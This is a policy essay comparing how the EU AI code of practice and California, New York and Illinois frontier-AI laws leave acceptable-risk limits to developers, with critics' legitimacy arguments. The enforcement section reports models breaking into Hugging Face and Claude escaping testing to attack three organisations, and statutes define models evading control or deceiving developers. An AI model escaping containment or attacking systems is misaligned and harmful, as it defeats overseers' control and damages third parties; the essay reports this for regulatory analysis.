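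A developer could also change a limit in its framework. It has to approve the framework at least two weeks before a release, but it can update the document later, as long as it records how and why. It must send the AI Office the full new version within five business days of approving it. If a company relaxed a limit shortly before a launch, the Office would therefore find out and could ask for an explanation, but the code does not require the company to seek permission.

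The code also doesn't require anyone outside the company to help choose the limit. The framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but the company would be allowed to answer that they don't. The code lists community consultations, along with web searches and literature reviews, as ways to gather information about a risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable, and the code leaves that optional.

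Another provision settles part of the question by treating existing models as a baseline. A developer may use a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 as a "safe reference model" if it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model that is no more capable or dangerous is exempt from some duties, including outside testing. This avoids pointless work on minor models. It also means that no one has to justify the older model's risks under the code's own procedure, so past decisions to release models become part of the test for new ones.

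### Two signatories with the same estimate

A hypothetical case shows how far the developer's own criterion can determine the result. Signatories A and B each have a model ready for release, and each estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will enable a biological attack with mass casualties. A accepts a yearly risk of up to 1 in 1,000, while B accepts only 1 in 100,000. Both have defined the capability tiers that the code requires and use these limits as an additional test, which Measure 4.1 allows. As their safety margin, both assume that the real risk could be ten times their estimate.

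| | Signatory A | Signatory B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk with the safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest yearly risk it accepts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Result under Measure 4.2 | May proceed | Must not proceed |
| Estimate it needs in order to proceed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A may release its model, though its risk estimate leaves no margin below its limit. It must justify that limit in the framework and explain in the Model Report why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. B must hold its model back until new safeguards reduce the estimate a hundredfold. Both companies have followed the code, but A's model exposes the public to a level of risk that B considers intolerable.

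B then has a commercial problem, because A is selling a product that B has withheld as too dangerous. B could find better safeguards, or it could raise its limit to match A's and record the reason in its framework.

The difference grows when several developers release models. Suppose ten companies each release one model at A's limit, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1% a year and nearly 10% over a decade. At B's limit, it would be about 0.1% over the decade. Each signatory has to assess the overall risk from its own model, but the code does not require anyone to add up the risks from all the models. The AI Office receives every report and could try to do this, but it would struggle if one company reported a probability and another reported "moderate".

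### What the AI Office could contest

A's estimate is the easiest part for the Office to challenge. The Model Report must contain the results of A's tests, with at least five random samples from each, and the Office can ask for more. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also lists the European Commission's power to request access to a model for its own evaluations. If the Office put the yearly risk at 1 in 500, A would exceed its own limit of 1 in 1,000, and nobody would need to discuss whether that limit was a good one. The Office can challenge the safety margin in a similar way, because A has to match it to the uncertainty in its methods.

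The Office would find it harder, though not impossible, to challenge the limit itself. Measure 4.1 calls for a justification, so the Office could reject one that rests only on A's need to keep up with competitors. It could also point to B, which faces the same danger and accepts a hundredth of the risk. A would reply that neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit, and that it has carried out each step. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which leaves open how far the risk must be reduced.

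The Office can act without proving that A broke a numerical rule. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm WSGR. Under the procedural rules for fines on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the developer must first have a chance to answer the preliminary findings. A developer that had followed the code in good faith seems more likely to face a demand for stronger safeguards than a fine. Either way, a public authority can overrule A, though, as with high-risk systems, it has no official level of acceptable risk to apply.

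The Office has almost no grounds to contest B's decision, because a company may be as cautious as it likes, even if the model it withholds would have sped up medical research.

### How the model should behave

Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to give the AI Office its model specification. The specification must list the topics the model should refuse and include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The measure does not prescribe any principles for the model to follow.

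Two developers could therefore submit opposite specifications and both satisfy Measure 7.1. One might have its model decline to say which party has the better tax policy, while the other has its model answer frankly. One might also let a shop that uses the model forbid it to mention cheaper rivals, which the other might treat as unfair to customers.

The Office could object to a specification that increased a systemic risk, such as one that told the model to hide from voters that it was working for a campaign. Most everyday choices about tone, politics and loyalty carry no such risk, or at least none that a developer would have to recognise. The code comes closest to addressing a trade-off in its preamble, which favours methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" but leaves the developer to decide how much of a reduction is undue.

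The code does not require developers to publish the specification, so the public may not see it, although OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Developers must publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code does not list the specification among the contents of these summaries, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

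### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Its formal powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's first months of enforcement will influence whether developers take the code seriously.

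The Commission still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's methods with the company. These talks may improve a risk assessment faster than a formal case would. But the Office has to protect the confidential information it receives, so if it persuaded A to lower its limit, outsiders might never learn what the old limit was or why the new one was better.

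Later in August the Commission used its formal powers for the first time, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It sent information requests to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most seem to have received questions about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that selected developers of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, what the developers did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. These questions are about whether a developer carries out its process properly, and none in Nemko Digital's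 account is about whether the developer's limit on acceptable risk is too high.

A more serious case arose from two incidents made public in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews treated this as the first real test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

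The Act's exemption for research may give the companies a defence. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during tests. The code covers development before release, and Measure 4.2 expressly applies to it, but the Commission has said that the code cannot extend the Act's obligations. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to enforce a signatory's commitment to stop a dangerous project before release, even though the decision to continue may be the most important one the developer makes.

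Under the code, a signatory must update its Model Report if a serious incident involving the model or a similar model materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If a model escapes during testing, the company could therefore have to defend its risk criteria again for a similar model already on sale, regardless of how the law treats the test.

Contesting those criteria requires people who understand the models as well as the developers do. The chairs had recommended 200 staff to implement the Act, including 100 in a safety unit. Some months before the formal powers began, 40 people were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. With so few people, the AI Office will probably check whether developers have followed their own frameworks more often than it questions the limits in them. The Commission could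 reduce the work of questioning limits by writing some into the code, which the AI Office must review at least every two years.

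## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

The EU code relies on a public office that can question a developer's decisions, while California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. No agency approves the framework, and the statute does not limit how much risk a developer may accept in it.

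The full duties apply only to large frontier developers. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer does not need a safety framework, however dangerous its model is, but it must report serious incidents and publish a short notice about each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

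Business groups objected to the revenue test, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators that September. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

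### The legislature named the harms

SB 53 settles which harms count more firmly than either EU text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

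- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A developer cannot remove risks from this list and need not add any. The hypothetical hiring system could reject thousands of qualified applicants without posing a catastrophic risk. The list also omits voter manipulation, which signatories of the EU code must assess.

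The figures are value choices too, and legislators changed them as the bill progressed. In July 2025, the bill required harm to more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But it also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and it covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. The final text lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and dropped both provisions.

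The changes could matter in practice. If a model acting on its own stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident far below the limit. An attack on a power grid also seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, because the criminal is supplying the human oversight.

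The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. The second exclusion follows advice to lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

### The developer sets the level

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection against theft and its response to incidents. The developer also defines its own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover them.

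A threshold of this kind marks the point where a model becomes dangerous enough to need attention. Unlike the acceptance criteria under the EU code, it need not mark a level of risk at which the developer must stop. SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A framework that lets the chief executive decide after "weighing risks and benefits" would arguably comply. The Assembly committee told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

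The July version would have required developers to disclose more about this choice. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasoning, the process it followed and the limitations of its assessments. The final act requires summaries of the assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps taken under the framework. A company can therefore publish its findings without explaining why it thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

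The commitments a developer makes are binding. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum fines.

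A law that requires developers to keep their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. If a developer promises to withhold any model that helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in more than 5% of trials, and then releases one that scores 6%, it has broken the law. The Attorney General would struggle to show a violation by another developer that promised "appropriate safeguards" and released a model that scores 20%. But publicity encourages precision, since journalists and rivals can compare developers' promises and ask why some are so vague. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how often anyone enforces the law, and there have already been allegations of breaches.

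A developer can also change the commitments in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not specify what counts as an adequate justification. Read literally, it would let a company relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 3 March and explain the change on 31 March. Signatories of the EU code have five business days to send a new framework to the AI Office.

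SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework itself, whereas the EU code requires at most a public summary. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

### What stays confidential, and what employees can report

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require that someone has already been hurt. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. In the July version of the bill, the theft alone was enough. Under the final wording, a model that escapes during testing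 and breaks into another company's computers does not fit the loss-of-control category if nobody is injured. The incident might still be reportable if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state learns something about the developers' choices that the public does not.

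The whistleblower rules reach a little further than the framework duty. They protect employees responsible for safety who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its own framework. An engineer who thinks a limit in the framework is too lax can therefore tell the Attorney General, who may pass the report to the legislature or the governor. But the Attorney General could not penalise the company under SB 53 for choosing that limit. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, so they don't cover an outside tester with the same worry.

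### Ordinary behaviour lies outside the law

SB 53 leaves nearly everything a chatbot does in an ordinary conversation to its developer. For example, the developer sets the model's political tone and decides whether it encourages or discourages a user who is thinking of quitting a job. The report on a new model must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but the statute does not govern what these should be. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 does not require developers to give the regulator a model specification.

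A model's refusals matter under these laws when they are a safeguard against catastrophe. If a company's framework relies on the model refusing certain questions about viruses, the company must carry out that policy, but it still decides how broad the refusals are.

### The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047

California nearly adopted a different rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill also required developers to write a safety protocol and implement it as written, but it added a standard that did not depend on the protocol. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They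 also could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Reasonable care is the negligence-law test that also came up in the drafting of Article 9. A court would have applied it, and SB 1047 listed factors for the court to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. All of these factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

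| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer follows its framework |
| Last word on acceptable risk under the statute | A court | The developer |
| Official guidance on acceptable risk | Yearly, from 2027 | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Highest civil penalty on a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

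In the EU example, signatory A accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack, while its competitor B accepts only 1 in 100,000. If A publishes its limit, follows it honestly and releases its model, and a terrorist then uses the model to kill hundreds of people, A has probably not violated SB 53. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the limit itself was unreasonable and cited B's protocol as evidence. If the computing power to train the model had cost $300 million, the penalty could have reached $30 million for a first violation. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to block the release before anyone died, whereas SB 53 itself provides only for a civil penalty.

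SB 1047 did not set a number for acceptable risk either. The developer would still have judged first, and it might have waited years to learn whether a court agreed, because catastrophes are rare and precedents would have accumulated slowly. Comparing each protocol with those of competitors could also have let the whole industry drift towards more risk, the danger that Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw in the "state of the art". To make the standard clearer, the bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, chosen by the governor and legislative leaders, to approve yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The bill would have moved the value choice from companies to courts and appointed experts, who answer to voters only indirectly but do not profit from a release.

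### Why California turned to disclosure

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not explain very well why SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large one. He did not mention the duty of reasonable care, and he called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. SB 53 kept the computing threshold he had criticised and added a revenue threshold.

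Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), makes a better case for disclosure. In passages the Assembly committee quotes, it compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else. If they have to publish what they know, legislators and outside experts can base policy on better evidence, without "stifling innovation" in the meantime.

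On this view, disclosure comes before any standard of conduct. In 2024, a court deciding what reasonable care required of a frontier developer would have had little guidance, because few companies had published a protocol and practices were changing fast. A few years of published frameworks and incident reports would give courts and legislators material to compare. The argument is good, but it justifies only a temporary arrangement. SB 53 sets no date for moving to a standard of acceptable risk, and the yearly recommendations it requires concern only which models and companies it covers.

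The working group supported third-party risk assessments as well as disclosure, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Legislators had proposed annual audits from 2030 but dropped them in response to opposition.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, defended it as a way to avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill, SB 1047. That description fits SB 1047's requirement that every developer be able to shut its models down, but not its duty of reasonable care, which prescribed no technique. Anthropic also argued that without a legal duty, companies might be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals. SB 53 makes it harder to cut back secretly, but a company can still do so openly by rewriting its framework and publishing a reason.

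Anthropic also observed that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Much of the critics' objection is that a law that turns existing company policies into duties also adopts the levels of risk in those policies. The legislature seems to have seen the limits of its approach, since it wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section of the act requires such care.

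SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence, and a court could then examine whether the developer's limit was reasonable. The published framework might help the claimant. But the claimant must have suffered harm and must prove that the developer caused it, which would be difficult after, for example, a biological attack in which several suppliers were involved and the perpetrator died. Even if the claimant won, few companies could pay full compensation for such an attack.

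### New York's RAISE Act

New York made the same change within a single law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

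The original version of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed this ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a duty to put safeguards in place before release is "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe the risks. A company can meet the second duty by describing the risks accurately and then releasing the model anyway.

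Pozza and colleagues note that New York's act allows a new state office to make rules, whereas California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust even the definition of a covered developer. New York's office might use its power to require more precise frameworks. Setting a maximum level of risk would be harder, because New York's legislature has just deleted the clause that would most naturally have supported such a limit.

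### Illinois's SB 315 and what an auditor can check

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have an independent third party audit them every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

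*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds that Illinois otherwise largely followed California and New York. An auditor can therefore verify only whether a company did what the law or its framework requires. The auditor could discover that the company had skipped a test, misreported a result or released a model above its own threshold, but would have no grounds to object to a very high threshold that the company had respected.

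The audit in SB 1047 would have covered more, including the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and every other duty in the bill's main section. An auditor would have had to form some view of whether the developer's limit was defensible. SB 1047 would also have required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which SB 53 does not. California's legislators dropped an audit from SB 53 that would have been closer to the one in Illinois, since it would have assessed compliance with developers' "own safety protocols".

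It is still worth checking whether developers follow their own frameworks, because a company that can quietly ignore its framework is effectively unconstrained. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a published summary whether the tests were done properly. An auditor can also report that a promise is too vague to verify, which would embarrass a developer that had kept it vague to protect itself.

### Federal plans to override the states

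Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together effectively set a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. Congress could replace that standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The White House has already tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that uses lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

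In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that, in return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

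A Senate draft from September would also override the state laws, but it would leave less of the decision to developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft includes a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A developer could follow its own framework fully and still have federal officials stop the release. Those officials would need a standard for deciding which models are unsafe, and none of the three state laws contains one they could use.

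## The argument that these choices belong to the public

In the EU and in the three states, a developer usually decides first how much risk is acceptable, and often nobody else ever examines the decision. Critics think this is wrong in principle, however conscientious the developer is. Their argument comes to four steps:

1. Judging a risk acceptable is a value judgement.
2. The rules assign that judgement to developers.
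3. Developers weigh the risk against their own profit and answer to no electorate.
4. The assignment is therefore illegitimate.

Someone could agree that the judgement is about values but deny that the law gave it to developers, or accept both points and not object. The conclusion that the public should make these choices also depends on an unstated assumption about which value judgements need public authority. For example, a newspaper decides whether a story is worth the distress it will cause a family, and hardly anyone wants a parliament to decide instead.

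### Why accepting a risk is a value judgement

Philosophers of science have argued about "inductive risk" since the 1950s. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The classic example compares a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Nearly everyone would want stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles work, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

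A developer faces the same question when it tests a model. If a chatbot gives a certain kind of bad answer in none of 300 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30,000 clean conversations, that upper limit falls to about 0.01%. The developer can use statistics to calculate these limits, but not to decide when to stop testing. Three hundred conversations are plenty if the bad answer is a dull film recommendation, but most people would want far more if it is a recipe for nerve gas.

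One reply is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. That may be true of scientists, but a developer has to release its model or hold it back. The reply also suggests that a developer could estimate the risk and leave a public body to decide whether to accept it, which the critics would welcome.

Baruch Fischhoff and other risk researchers added in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks in isolation. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be worth accepting for heart surgery but not for a haircut. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the benefits and the alternatives as well as the danger. This makes the critics' task harder, because a legislature that set one acceptable level of risk for every AI system would get it wrong for most of them.

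Orwat and colleagues find value judgements at every stage of AI risk regulation, beginning long before anyone sets an acceptable level of risk. The table lists the main judgements and the body that first makes each one under the AI Act.

| Choice | Example | Who chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| The type of regulation | Duties that depend on risk, or the same principles for every system | The legislature |
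| Which risks to cover | Leaving the media out of the high-risk list | Mainly the legislature |
| What a right means in practice | Whether privacy is more than secrecy | Standards bodies and developers |
| How to measure and combine risks | Reducing discrimination to one score | Standards bodies and developers |
| How to settle conflicts between values | Efficiency against attention to the individual | Mostly developers, outside the banned uses |
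| How much risk to accept | The error rate that applicants must bear | Developers |

The choice of a risk-based law was contentious. According to Orwat and colleagues, the Commission thought that rules independent of risk would enforce existing rights law more effectively, but rejected them because of the cost to companies and administrators. Orwat and colleagues also argue that someone must keep revisiting the balance between values, because technology changes it. For example, a society may have accepted security cameras without accepting cameras that infer people's moods and personalities.

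Unlike toxic chemicals, rights have no dose-response curve, and no common unit exists for comparing a loss of dignity with a loss of free expression. Rights also belong equally to everyone, so Orwat and colleagues hold that accepting a rights risk for some percentage of the population denies those people equal moral worth.

That last claim goes too far. Every method of choosing employees, including interviews, leads to some mistakes, and courts sometimes convict innocent people after a careful trial. Accepting a known error rate need not show contempt for the people it affects, especially if nobody can tell in advance who they will be and every alternative is worse. Errors that fall predictably on one group, or that the developer could easily have prevented, are much harder to defend. Orwat and colleagues themselves accept that most rights, though not human dignity, can be limited under strict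 conditions.

The contrast with chemicals is also weaker than it looks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) recalls that when regulators had to apply animal studies of carcinogens in food to humans, they settled on a factor of 100. The number looked scientific, but it was a policy decision that relied a good deal on intuition. This makes rights less of a special case, but it strengthens the first step of the critics' argument, because if a limit on a carcinogen contains a value judgement, a limit on wrongful rejections surely does too.

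### Whether the law gave the judgement to developers

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) describe the Act as "meta-regulation", which is much the same as management-based regulation. They question whether developers should judge which risks are acceptable, since the people who bear those risks might judge them very differently. Unlike new medicines, most high-risk AI systems can go on sale without approval from a public body.

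Their evidence on self-assessment comes from other products. They cite a two-year comparison of toy safety in which recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. More active European inspectors might explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. Outside certification has failed too. About 40,000 women in France received PIP breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although a German certifier had approved the implants. PIP had chosen a procedure in which the certifier audited its quality system and did not have to inspect the implants.

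In both cases the law or a standard had already defined what counted as safe, and manufacturers fell short of it. The cases therefore show how hard it is to check compliance, but little about who should choose the standard. They do make it difficult to rely on supervision to solve the problem. If a certifier can miss the wrong grade of silicone, an inspector with a file of test results could easily miss a lenient judgement about fairness.

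Kaminski is more worried that nobody will notice the judgement at all. Risk regulation carries what she calls "policy baggage", a set of familiar tools with known faults. It works best on harms that people can count and tends to neglect others. It also aims to fix a technology so that people can use it, which makes it poorly suited to deciding whether they should use it at all. When technical experts settle a policy question as though it were a scientific one, outsiders struggle to see that there was anything to debate. Wendy Wagner, whose work on toxic chemicals Kaminski draws on, called this the "science charade". For example, a statement that a hiring system "passed its bias test" hides the choice of test, the groups compared and the threshold for passing.

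Kaminski, writing about the draft AI Act, objected that AI laws mostly offered nothing to the individuals they were supposed to protect. The final Act addresses some of her criticism. People can now complain to an authority, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. But even if a rejected applicant learns how the tool contributed to the decision, the Act gives them no right to contest the error rate that the tool's developer accepted.

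Defenders reply, with good reason, that legislators could not have listed every acceptable error rate for every use of AI, and that all law leaves something to judgement because someone has to interpret its words. Smuha and Yeung accept that all law requires judgement, but answer that it matters who does the interpreting. Europe's data-protection law is also full of broad principles, but public regulators publish guidance on them, usually after inviting comments on a draft. The Commission must issue similar guidelines under the AI Act, so Smuha and Yeung's objection will be weaker if the guidelines deal with acceptable risk and stronger if they don't.

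The other reply is that developers made these choices before any AI law existed. A company that sold a hiring tool in 2020 had to obey discrimination law, but otherwise it could accept any error rate and keep no record of why. Article 9 now requires a documented process and thresholds fixed in advance, and SB 53 requires a published framework. On this account, the law reduced a freedom developers already had rather than giving it to them.

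This is historically correct, and critics should not write as though legislatures had handed over a power they once exercised. But it doesn't fully excuse the legislatures. The European Parliament had proposed a test of reasonableness, and California's legislature had passed a duty of reasonable care. Lawmakers considered ways to limit the developer's judgement further and chose not to adopt them. Kaminski similarly argues that the decision to regulate AI through risk management is itself a choice of values, even though it looks like a choice of method.

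The laws also differ in how far they narrow a developer's freedom by requiring it to give reasons. The EU code requires reasons for the acceptance criteria themselves, SB 53 requires them only for changes to the framework, and Article 9 requires them for neither. A developer that has to defend its limits in writing will probably avoid the least defensible ones, but if it never has to mention them, a duty to document its process may change little.

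A law can even strengthen the developer's position. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, warn in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025) that private governance can create ceremonial structures that make a company's acts look legitimate but do little for the public values at stake. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in American employment law, in which judges came to treat companies' own compliance structures as evidence that they had complied. A hiring tool that carries the EU's CE mark of conformity may seem to have official approval for its error rate, even though no official has seen that rate.

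In *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement*, Cohen and Waldman (2023) trace the problem to a style of government. For about 25 years, they write, legal scholars have discussed the turn towards informal guidance, negotiation and private partners, some praising its flexibility and others calling it an abdication. Cohen and Waldman think both sides have neglected the techniques that came with it. As Mulligan and Bamberger summarise the argument, regulators rely on risk models, digital controls and data analysis, and end up concentrating on efficiency and process. If so, a public agency that used the same techniques might overlook the same values as a company, and transferring the decision to the state would then achieve less than the critics hope. Cohen and Waldman do not recommend returning to older forms of regulation, because those were built for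 the harms of an industrial economy.

### Whether developers are the wrong people to decide

Orwat and colleagues prefer courts and legislatures because these bodies have to ask whether a limit on a right is justified, while a developer asks whether a safeguard is worth its cost to the company. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate to the aim. It must also leave the core of the right intact.

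The two approaches can lead to opposite results on the same facts. Suppose the hypothetical hiring system wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants a year, and a human review would reverse 60 of those rejections for €50,000. The employer fills its vacancies either way, so it will pay almost nothing extra for a tool with the review, and a developer looking at its profits will leave the review out. A court would take the 60 applicants into account and ask whether the review is a less intrusive way of achieving the employer's legitimate aim. Since the review would cost about €830 for each of them, the court might well conclude that the developer should have included it. Even a careful and honest developer could get this wrong, because most of the loss falls on people who are not its customers.

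Scale makes the conflict of interest worse. A prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to one firm, while a popular hiring tool applies the same rule at every firm that uses it. Developers also differ in how much risk they accept, so people's protection will depend on which company's product assesses them. Orwat and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has the same rights.

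Developers are judging their own case, which is a more serious objection than the complaint that they "answer to no electorate". European judges do not stand for election either, and few critics object to their deciding how far a company may limit someone's rights. Judges have authority partly because they have no stake in the case, give public reasons and can be overturned on appeal. Customers, insurers and the fear of bad publicity may push a developer towards caution, but they don't make it impartial.

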